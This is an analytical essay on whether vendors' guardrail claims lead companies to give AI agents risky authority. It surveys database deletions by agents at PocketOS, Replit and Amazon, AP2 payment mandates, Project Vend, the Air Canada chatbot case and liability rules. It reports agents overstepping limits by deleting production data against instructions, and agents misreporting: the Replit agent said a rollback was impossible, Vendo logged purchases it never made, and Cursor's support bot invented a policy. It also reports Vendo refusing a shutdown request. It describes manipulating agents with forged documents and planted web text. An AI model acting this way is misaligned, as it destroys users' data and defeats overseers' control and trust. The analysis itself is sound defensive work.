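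The nearest match comes from Oasis Security, one of those partners. Its *Oasis x Cursor* describes "Command guardrails", which detect high-risk terminal commands and either refuse them or ask for approval. It also describes a "Production step-up", which requires explicit approval when an agent touches production systems. Both depend on hooks and on a policy that the customer sets. Crane may have combined wording from different places or quoted a Cursor page that has since changed.

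Even if the quotation is exact, "can" may mean only that the feature is available. A claim that Cursor had certainly published before the deletion supports Crane's argument better. Cursor called guardrails its "primary protection" and said they included manual approval of sensitive actions by default. A customer who read that and kept the default could reasonably expect a person to see a command before it deleted a database.

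### Did a claim lead PocketOS to grant the access?

Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to production. Crane describes no such decision. He says PocketOS gave the agent a task in staging and the agent found the production credential by itself. PocketOS made the access possible by leaving the token where the agent could read it, but that alone doesn't count as licensing the access.

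Crane writes that if PocketOS had known the token could delete production volumes, "we would never have stored it". PocketOS mistakenly thought the token was limited to domains. Crane says Railway gave no warning that it wasn't, but he doesn't say Railway had promised such a limit. A clear notice when PocketOS created the token might have prevented the loss, but more modest marketing from Cursor might not have, because the token would still have been in the file.

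Cursor's claims may have had more influence on how closely PocketOS supervised the agent. Crane stresses that the company paid for the best model, wrote explicit safety rules and set everything up as vendors recommend. He evidently thought this made the arrangement safe. If PocketOS turned off command approval for that reason, the case would come close to licensing. But Crane doesn't say that the company turned approval off, or that it would otherwise have kept it on.

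The old backup raises a similar possibility. The Daily WTF infers that PocketOS had once kept copies outside Railway's volume system and then stopped. If it stopped because Railway offered volume backups, a vendor's safeguard replaced a better one. That would be risk compensation, since the agent gained no new access. Crane doesn't explain the three-month gap, and PocketOS may have forgotten to make newer copies.

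### Who was at fault

The Daily WTF makes the fullest case against PocketOS. The company left a production key where an agent could find it, didn't find out what the key could access, didn't read the documentation for its backups, and had no recent copy with a second provider. Crane lists earlier incidents in which Cursor's agents ignored instructions, including one in December 2025 that led a Cursor employee to acknowledge a critical bug in Plan Mode. The Daily WTF argues that if the dangers were so well known, PocketOS had even less excuse for loose supervision. That argument holds only if Crane knew of the incidents beforehand, and he may have looked them up afterwards.

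Computing reports that many people on X also blamed the user, but it partly supports Crane's reply. PocketOS had combined a well-regarded model with a widely used editor, and its hosting company, Railway, was encouraging customers to use coding agents. Crane says Railway had promoted its connection for AI agents on April 23, the day before the deletion.

The critics are right that PocketOS could have dealt with the token and the backups using ordinary security practice. A careless employee or a thief could have done the same damage with that token. The critics are less fair about how much the token could access, because Railway admits that its process steered users towards too much access. The Daily WTF also says that PocketOS put the token in its shared code, but Crane mentions only a file, and Abdelwahab mentions a token stored on the user's machine.

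The evidence only partly supports the defence that PocketOS followed its vendors' advice. PocketOS used a strong model and wrote rules, as advised. Cursor also advised customers to keep the default approvals on, and it is unknown whether PocketOS did.

Crane and The Daily WTF also disagree about what Railway's API should have done. Crane wants every destructive request to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to a person. The Daily WTF replies that most cloud providers don't offer this, because they treat a valid credential as proof that the caller meant the request. Automated scripts depend on this, since no person is there to answer. But Railway already had a safeguard that didn't depend on someone being there to confirm. When a person deleted a volume through its website, the deletion waited 48 hours and the user could undo it, while the same deletion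 through the API was immediate.

### Railway's new assurances

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups. PocketOS had alerted Cooper within ten minutes, so the delay would have given it ample time to cancel the deletion. The delay protects customers whatever agent, model or editor they use. It would not help if an agent deleted the records inside a database but left the volume in place. A customer who overlooked a deletion on Friday evening would also have only until Sunday evening to cancel it.

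In the same post, Abdelwahab promotes Railway's MCP server, the connection for AI agents that Crane had criticized. Users log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. The tokens are short-lived and are not kept on the user's disk. Abdelwahab adds that the agent gets a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

This claim is too strong. A fixed set of tools limits the kinds of action an agent can take through the connection, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database. An agent can also bypass the connection. On April 24 the agent used an old token to call the API directly, and it could do the same if a customer connected the MCP server but left such a token on the same computer. Short-lived tokens are a good reason to replace the old ones, but they don't justify giving an agent more access while the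 old ones still work.

Railway also has a feature called Guardrails, and the title of Abdelwahab's post promises that guardrails will fix the problem. The feature's two policies restrict how team members without administrator rights can open services to the public internet. Neither would have blocked the deletion, but a buyer who saw "Guardrails" in Railway's settings after reading that title could easily think the feature would have.

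### Replit, Terraform and Kiro

The same test applies to three other incidents. They became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often guardrail claims lead companies to grant access safely.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, which sells a platform for building software by describing it in words. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent's output afterwards acknowledged breaking explicit instructions. The freeze seems to have been steering, since a hard control would have blocked the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

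Lemkin clearly expected the agent to obey. He asked on X how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders". But Fortune doesn't report that a promise from Replit had persuaded him to give the agent access to live data. The product's design more likely explains the access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and production databases only after the deletion, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. As at PocketOS, the user assumed a boundary that the software didn't enforce.

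The Terraform deletion of February 2026 is different because the user knew the agent was working on production systems. Terraform creates and deletes servers and databases according to written plans, and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, says he wanted to add a new website to the setup that already ran an online course platform. Claude, working through Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

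Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked Claude to remove only the duplicates, then pointed it to an archive from the old computer. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and then proposed running Terraform's destroy command. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the whole course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

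Grigorev calls the incident "my fault" and cites no guardrail claim. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, notes that some coders prefer to let Claude Code act with fewer approvals, partly to save time. Grigorev knowingly gave up the check that could have stopped the deletion, and he cites habit and convenience as his reasons. He also says he relied too much on backups he had never fully tested. The backups may have made him less careful, though he doesn't say they influenced his decision to let Claude run the commands. He now reviews every plan and runs Terraform himself.

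The third incident happened inside Amazon, which was both the vendor and the deployer. In the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, four people familiar with the matter said that AWS engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

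Amazon replied that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) had caused the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent did. Amazon is right that the permissions let the agent do the damage, and its remedy was a hard control on them, mandatory peer review for production access. But Gizmodo's distinction matters too, because an engineer who has to type the deletion personally has another chance to notice the mistake.

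Amazon also denied that a second event had affected AWS, calling the Financial Times' claim "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The two statements are compatible if the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon told the Financial Times after the outage that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default. It did not say whether Kiro had asked that day or whether the engineer had relied on this guardrail. The newspaper also reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking whether they did. An engineer could therefore have had a reason to give Kiro the job without believing any claim about its safety.

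## Agents that spend money or answer customers

PocketOS and Grigorev eventually recovered their data from surviving copies, but restoring a copy can't undo a payment or a promise to a customer. Payment companies have started to build limits on agents into the payment itself, but no third party like a card network checks a support agent's email before the customer reads it.

### What the user signs in Google's payment protocol

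Online payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy". When an agent pays instead, the seller can't tell whether anyone asked for the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for this situation, in September 2025. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on "mandates", signed digital documents that state what an agent may buy and how it may pay.

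Suppose the furniture shop needs 50 bulbs for its lamps, and the owner wants an agent to buy them without asking again. The agent drafts the conditions: 50 bulbs, at most $200, within a week. The owner sees them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, and approves them with a fingerprint. The owner has then signed a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money. Both are "open" because the agent hasn't chosen a seller yet. Both also name the agent's signing key, so another agent that got hold of them couldn't use them.

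The agent then finds a seller that offers 50 bulbs for $190. The seller signs the offer, which fixes the goods and the price. The agent makes "closed" mandates for this one purchase, signs them with its key and sends them with the owner's open mandates. The closed mandates contain a hash of the offer, a short code computed from the offer that would no longer match if anyone changed it. Three parties then check the purchase.

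| Who checks | What they check | In the bulb purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and sometimes the card network | The signatures, and whether the payment meets the owner's conditions | $190 is within the $200 limit |
| The seller | Whether the fingerprint matches its own offer, and whether the goods meet the owner's conditions | The order is for 50 bulbs |
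| The seller's payment processor | Whether the payment credential is meant for this purchase | The credential is for this order |

AP2 requires that ordinary code make these checks, even at a company that uses an agent to handle sales, so they are hard controls. A web page might lead the agent to act as if its budget were $2,000, but the wallet would still reject any payment over $200 for the order.

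Afterwards, the seller and the processor issue signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these show what the owner approved, what the seller offered and whether the payment went through. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a dispute over them should proceed.

AP2 also has a mode for owners who are present at the end of the purchase. They see and sign the finished order, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake.

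### What a valid signature leaves open

The bulbs arrive and don't fit the lamps. The agent may have confused two sizes of screw base, the seller may have falsely stated on its page that the bulbs fit every lamp, or an outsider may have planted text there telling agents to choose this product. The signatures, the fingerprint and the $190 would be the same in each case, and also if the agent had overlooked a seller with the right bulbs for $120. The mandates prove that the owner authorized a purchase of this kind, but they don't show what the agent read or why it picked these bulbs.

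Google's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes proof of the user's intent as "directly addressing the risk of agent error or hallucination". Such proof does address errors that break a signed condition, such as a $250 payment above the signed limit, but not bad choices that meet the conditions. Elsewhere, the documentation describes the aim more modestly, as providing evidence that helps payment networks work out who is accountable.

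The owner could have prevented the mistake by including the exact product number in the conditions, because the seller's software would then have rejected any other bulb. In one of Google's examples, the agent buys a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. In another, the agent buys two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but somebody has to decide what counts as close. AP2 lets a seller ask the buyer to come back and confirm a vague request, although a seller may not want to interrupt a sale.

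Another weakness is that the agent helps draft the conditions. If the owner asks for bulbs with a small screw base and the agent leaves that detail out, an owner who signs quickly approves bulbs of any kind. The agent has to repeat the request back before the owner signs, but this catches the omission only if the owner reads it carefully.

An agent might also try to use one $200 permission at several sellers. The specification forbids the agent from presenting a permission again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The wallet provider would have to keep its own record of used permissions to catch an agent that broke the rule.

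### What the card networks promise

Under Agent Pay, its scheme for purchases by agents, Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it may transact on the network. In March 2026 Mastercard announced an addition called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work with AP2. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, asks how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". Mastercard's answer is a tamper-resistant record of who authorized the agent, what the instructions were, and how the agent and the seller arrived at the purchase.

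The last part could help the owner of the useless bulbs if it preserved the seller's false statement, but Fourez doesn't say how much of the exchange the record keeps. Fourez also promises consumers "peace of mind that delegation does not mean loss of control". Like Google's claim, this goes too far, because a good record helps people argue about a purchase afterwards but doesn't make the agent choose better bulbs.

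The record may even help the seller in a dispute. Fiserv, a payment processor adopting the system, says in the announcement that it will help merchants "strengthen dispute outcomes". If the seller can show a valid mandate for 50 bulbs at up to $200, the furniture shop may find it harder to get its $190 back.

Visa makes a narrower claim for its rival scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it launched in October 2025. Visa says the protocol helps merchants verify agents and avoid malicious bots, but a verified agent can still buy the wrong thing. At the launch, VentureBeat reported that Visa had not explained in detail how it would handle disputes over unauthorized purchases by agents.

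Executives from eight companies praise Verifiable Intent in Mastercard's announcement, and some say it will let agents pay or act safely. None describes an agent that their company had previously kept from spending money. The endorsements show that payment companies use safety as an argument for letting agents buy things, but not that the argument changed anyone's decision.

### Project Vend

Anthropic tested how an agent handles money by having one run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Its partner Andon Labs, which tests whether agents can run real businesses, supplied and restocked the shop. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the chat service Slack. Anthropic reported on the first phase in June 2025 and the second in December (*Project Vend*, 2025). The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office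 Vending Machine* (2025) describes a version that journalists ran in their own newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025.

| Trial | Model | Control on purchases | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Orders went through Andon Labs | Lost money |
| Anthropic, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | A person checked every purchase | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
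| Newsroom, first version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A person approved every purchase | More than $1,000 in the red |
| Newsroom, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No approval needed for orders up to $80 | Gave everything away again; no separate figure |

In the first phase, Anthropic told Claudius in its written instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 and that it shouldn't place excessively large orders. These instructions were steering, and they covered only part of the problem. Anthropic reports that the steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than they cost. Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate were 99% of its customers. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A person checking purchases could not have stopped the discounts or the misdirected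 payments.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a newer model and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, collect a customer's money before ordering, and browse suppliers' websites. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. This is a good example of narrow authority, because the agent could handle most of a purchase but could not spend money.

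The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared. Anthropic doesn't report how many purchases people refused. It also changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the missing payment interface. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to instructing Claudius to research each product before quoting a price and a delivery date, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits.

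The check on purchases did not cover every commitment the agent could make. One employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius was ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. No money would have changed hands until January, so a control on payments would have come too late to stop Claudius from making the contract.

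Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message to Claudius about a $15,000 revenue target, Cash made a subtraction error of $63.55. Anthropic concludes that the business may have become profitable despite Cash, and notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. A vendor that offers a second model as a guardrail should be able to show that the second model catches mistakes the first one makes.

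### The newsroom trial

The newsroom started with a balance of $1,000. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel, and one of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius announced a two-hour giveaway. Another journalist then cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius dropped all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away.

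Claudius bought these things during the first version, when the reporter Joanna Stern still had to approve purchases. Stern was running an experiment and had little reason to be strict, but human approval offers little protection if the approver is curious to see what happens.

In the second version, Claudius could place orders of up to $80 without approval. This limit would have stopped it from buying another PlayStation on its own, but a dozen orders at the limit would have used up $960 of the starting balance. Long then produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and Cash asked for confirmation from a board member. But after the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the minutes and everything was free again. A rule in the checkout software against selling below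 cost would have prevented both giveaways, however persuasive the documents were.

Neither organization gave the agent this freedom because of a guardrail claim. Anthropic wanted to see what would go wrong, and it added no new classifiers or other sophisticated defences for the second phase. Stern agreed to the newsroom trial because it "sounded fun". Anthropic had offered the newspaper a newer and supposedly smarter version, but that is a claim about ability, not guardrails. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, said the model had fewer guardrails than the one sold to the public, so the losses are a poor measure of how well Anthropic's commercial safeguards work.

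Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, as saying that humans probably couldn't do much better with the vending machine. Petersson has a company to promote, and the newer ventures have gone less smoothly. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) reports that the company's AI-run boutique had been "limping along" since it opened on April 10. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent at the company's café there ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A signed mandate authorizing the agent to buy ingredients would have allowed both orders.

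Petersson says agents do better in simpler businesses, which is another reason to keep their authority narrow. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. Andon Labs limits the agent's power at the San Francisco boutique. The agent chose the two full-time workers, but Andon Labs employs them itself and guarantees their pay, so a similar mistake about wages shouldn't reduce what they earn.

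### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger on X its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The agent's owner was Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

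Pash had put $50,000 in a digital wallet and let the agent trade with it. Strangers then created a joke currency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the currency and sending it to people who begged for money online.

One of the agent's sessions crashed because the name in a tool call exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old messages to catch up. It learned about its habit but not about the tokens it already owned. When the next person asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent the person all of them.

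Pash puts the loss at about $450,000 and the OECD at $441,000, while *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives roughly $250,000. Pash hadn't paid for the tokens, and the publicity increased trading, which earned the agent fees. By the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000. A company that lost its own cash this way could hardly count on recovering it.

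OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, prompts it to save important facts before condensing the older messages in a long conversation. This safeguard never ran because the conversation crashed before OpenClaw could condense it. A $500 limit on each transfer, enforced outside the model, would have prevented the financial loss regardless of what the agent remembered. A signature check would not have prevented it, because the agent was authorized to use the wallet.

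Pash doesn't cite any vendor's safeguard as a reason for giving the agent money. For weeks he had only let it read, write and talk to him, and he explains the change by saying that "harmless is boring and I got bored". He knew how the memory system worked and which facts a new session would lose. Better information about OpenClaw's guardrails might therefore not have changed his decision.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

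A chatbot that only answers questions can also cost a company money, if a customer relies on a wrong answer. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling after a death in the family. Its chatbot said that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept such requests after the trip.

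Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

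The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and made negligently, and that reasonably relying on it caused a loss. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also cited its contract terms but didn't submit them.

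Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare, so Moffatt had overpaid by C$650.88. With interest and fees, the award came to C$812.02. A chatbot can repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks, so an airline could owe much more in total.

Many customer agents now link to their sources, and a deployer might count the links as a safeguard. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page, but that didn't protect the airline from liability. Customers still had to check the answer themselves. A tool that compares answers with the company's policy before sending them, as AWS's Automated Reasoning checks try to do, would at least address the problem of wrong answers reaching customers.

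It is unclear from the decision whether Air Canada had relied on such a tool or on a vendor's promise. According to Rivers, the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unknown who built it, whether it used a language model, and why Air Canada let it answer customers without review. The case is evidence that a company can be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but it doesn't support the licensing effect.

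### Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, some Cursor customers found that switching computers logged them out. When one asked why, "Sam", an AI support agent that Cursor had deployed, replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Sam was an AI bot, and it had invented the policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the story spread quickly among programmers and that some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Neither Cursor nor Goldman says how many cancelled, so the cost is unknown. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologized and said that customers could use several machines. He said the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts.

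A content filter would probably have passed the bot's polite answer. A check against Cursor's written policies might have caught it, but only if the check also rejected claims the policies didn't mention. An employee who knew the product could have stopped the email before it went out.

According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, Truell said that Cursor used AI-assisted responses as "the first filter for email support". The false answer reached the customer even though "first filter" could suggest that a person handled the harder cases. Cursor refunded the customer who raised the problem and began labelling AI responses in its support emails. The label gives customers a reason to be sceptical but doesn't make a false answer less likely, so it leaves part of the checking to them, as Air Canada's link did.

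Truell didn't say why Cursor had trusted the bot to answer without review, and Cursor didn't respond to Goldman's request for comment. Neither account mentions a vendor's guardrail. The volume of email at a fast-growing company would be enough to explain the decision.

Goldman also quotes Amr Awadallah, the chief executive of Vectara, which sells tools for reducing false answers from AI. Awadallah says businesses like the idea of autonomous agents but are "extremely worried" that one false answer could lead to a damaging action, and that the industry has to solve this before agents can spread widely. He is presenting the licensing effect as a business opportunity. He may well be right about what customers want, but he doesn't name a company that gave an agent more freedom after buying such a tool.

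### A customer agent under pressure in 2026

A 2026 trial at Fortune suggests that agents had become harder to fool, but it also shows that they could still fail honest customers. Before a conference in June, Andon Labs gave about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters access to an agent called Vendo, which was meant to buy essentials for attendees. The journalists asked for firearms and marijuana, and Vendo refused. One of them used Claude to forge a letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that too. In a trial at the Wall Street Journal about six months earlier, an agent had given away its stock after being shown a forged document. The two trials used different setups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

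Vendo did worse with the ordinary orders. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several requests and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Comparing Vendo's notes with the sellers' receipts would have revealed the missing orders.

A journalist also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. Refusing may have been the right response to someone without the authority to stop it. But whoever is responsible for an agent needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the agent's agreement, such as cancelling its payment key.

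As in the newsroom trial, Andon Labs and Fortune wanted to see what Vendo would do. Lichtenberg doesn't report that a promised safeguard persuaded them to let it place orders.

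## Who pays when the guardrail did not cover the loss

When an agent pays the wrong person or misinforms a customer, the deployer usually bears the loss first, because the money leaves its account or the customer seeks compensation from it, as Jake Moffatt did from Air Canada. To recover some of the loss from the vendor, the deployer needs a legal ground. Whether a guardrail claim provides one depends largely on the contract.

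### What the contract does to a claim

A few kinds of clause are common in business software contracts, though terms vary by vendor and large customers can negotiate their own. A vendor's product page might claim that its guardrails prevent incorrect refunds.

| Clause | What it usually does | Effect on the claim about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises that the product will work broadly as its documentation describes | The documentation may promise less than the product page |
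| Disclaimer | Rules out any other promise, such as freedom from errors | A wrong refund is not in itself a breach |
| Customer's responsibilities | Makes the customer answer for its settings, credentials and use of the product | The vendor can blame a filter that the customer never switched on |
| Entire agreement | Replaces everything the vendor said before the contract, including its marketing | The product page is not a contractual promise |
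| Liability cap | Sets the most the vendor will pay, often a year's fees | Even a successful claim may recover little |

A warranty tied to the documentation can hurt a buyer who read only the product page. Suppose a shop bought a product under such a warranty, and the product, like AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, only reported its findings. If the shop's agent sent a customer a false answer that the product had flagged, the shop would struggle to show a breach, because the product had worked as documented.

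The clause on the customer's responsibilities matters most for safeguards that the customer has to set up, such as Cursor's hooks. By default, actions go through if a hook crashes, and a vendor could argue that a customer who kept this default had accepted the risk.

An entire-agreement clause often doesn't protect a vendor that lied to make the sale, although this depends on the contract's governing law. But a lie is harder to prove than a broken promise, because the buyer may have to show what the vendor knew and that the buyer relied on the statement. An approval file that cites the vendor's claim would help show reliance, even if an executive included the claim mainly to avoid blame.

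Buyers can avoid much of this trouble by writing the guardrail claim into the contract. The furniture chain could ask the vendor to promise that its software will reject any refund above the price paid, and to accept a higher liability cap if it doesn't. That promise carries little financial risk for a vendor with a hard control, but much more for one whose filter catches only some wrong refunds. Agreement is therefore evidence of a hard control, perhaps better evidence than a certificate. A refusal is weaker evidence that the control is missing, since some vendors refuse every change to their standard terms.

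### A $240,000 loss under a one-year cap

Suppose the chain pays $30,000 a year for its refund agent and has set no limit on refunds. After an update, the agent starts misreading decimal points and refunds $600 for $60 lamps. It does this 500 times before anybody notices, so the chain has overpaid by $270,000. Some customers return a total of $50,000, and the chain spends $20,000 sorting out its accounts, which leaves it with a loss of $240,000.

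The contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Even if the chain wins its case outright, it gets $30,000 and bears the other $210,000, or 87.5% of the loss. If it signed up only four months ago, it can recover at most the $10,000 it has paid. The cap may count only the fees for the product at fault. If the guardrail was an add-on costing $1,200 a year, the vendor would owe at most 0.5% of the loss.

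A cap is also only a maximum, and the chain first has to prove a breach. If it has a 40% chance of winning $30,000 and would spend $15,000 in legal fees it couldn't recover, it would lose $3,000 on average by suing. The vendor would probably know this too when negotiating a settlement.

Vendors have a good reason to cap their liability, because one faulty update can reach all their customers at once. A vendor with 1,000 customers like the chain takes in $30 million a year, and the same mistake at all of them would cost $240 million. No company could cover such losses on a $30,000 product without charging much more or insuring the risk, so the cap is not a sign that the guardrail is bad. But because of the cap, the chain should decide how much authority to give the agent as if it will bear nearly all of a large loss itself.

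The chain's customers haven't agreed to the vendor's cap. If the agent had promised them discounts instead, the chain might have had to honour every promise and could still have recovered only $30,000 from the vendor.

### When a false safety claim is unlawful

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a vendor can't use one to stop a regulator from acting on a false advertisement. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. DataGuidance, a service that tracks regulation, describes the deception in one such case as misrepresentations or deceptive omissions of material fact. A fact is material if it is likely to affect a buyer's decision.

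The case concerned Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based scanners that look for weapons at entrances. About 800 schools in 40 states used them, according to Gizmodo. MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Evolv Technologies Over Alleged False Claims About AI Security Scanners* reports that Evolv said its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items like binders, laptops and water bottles. Evolv also said that visitors wouldn't have to take anything out of their bags, and that the scanners were more accurate and cheaper to run than traditional metal detectors.

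In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the complaint objected to "false or unsupported claims". The word "unsupported" matters for guardrails because a vendor that advertises a catch rate without properly testing it can face a complaint even if nobody has shown that the real rate is lower.

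Evolv settled but denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*, so the settlement is not a court's finding that its claims were false. The order barred Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners detect, how they perform and what tests of them had found. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years. Only schools that signed between April 2022 and June 2023 got this option, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

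The commissioners disagreed even about this remedy. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but not the right to cancel. Ferguson supported the whole order but thought the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Cancelling would free a school from later payments but would not compensate anyone for a weapon that a scanner had missed.

The furniture chain could expect similar limits if a regulator acted against its vendor. An order might end the misleading advertisement and perhaps the contract, but it would not return the $240,000. The chain could use the regulator's evidence in its own lawsuit, but the cap would still apply unless the law set it aside.

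The rule on omissions may be more relevant to guardrail claims than the rule on false statements. Suppose a vendor truthfully advertises that its filter stops 88% of harmful content and recommends it for agents that handle payments, but the advertising doesn't mention that the filter never checks the amount of a payment. A buyer could reasonably argue that the omitted fact was material. The vendor would reply that the fact was in its documentation, which professional buyers read. The Evolv settlement doesn't resolve whether disclosure in the documentation is enough.

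At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm named the FTC's prohibition on deception and state tort law as possible grounds for holding AI companies to account (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Tort law lets people claim for harm without a contract. Ohm argued that these old principles were flexible enough for new technology, but he also wanted Congress to go further.

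### What the EU requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on deployers of "high-risk" systems. Stand-alone systems count as high-risk when companies use them in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that refunds lamps is probably not high-risk, but it may well become so if the furniture chain also lets it decide which customers may buy a sofa on credit.

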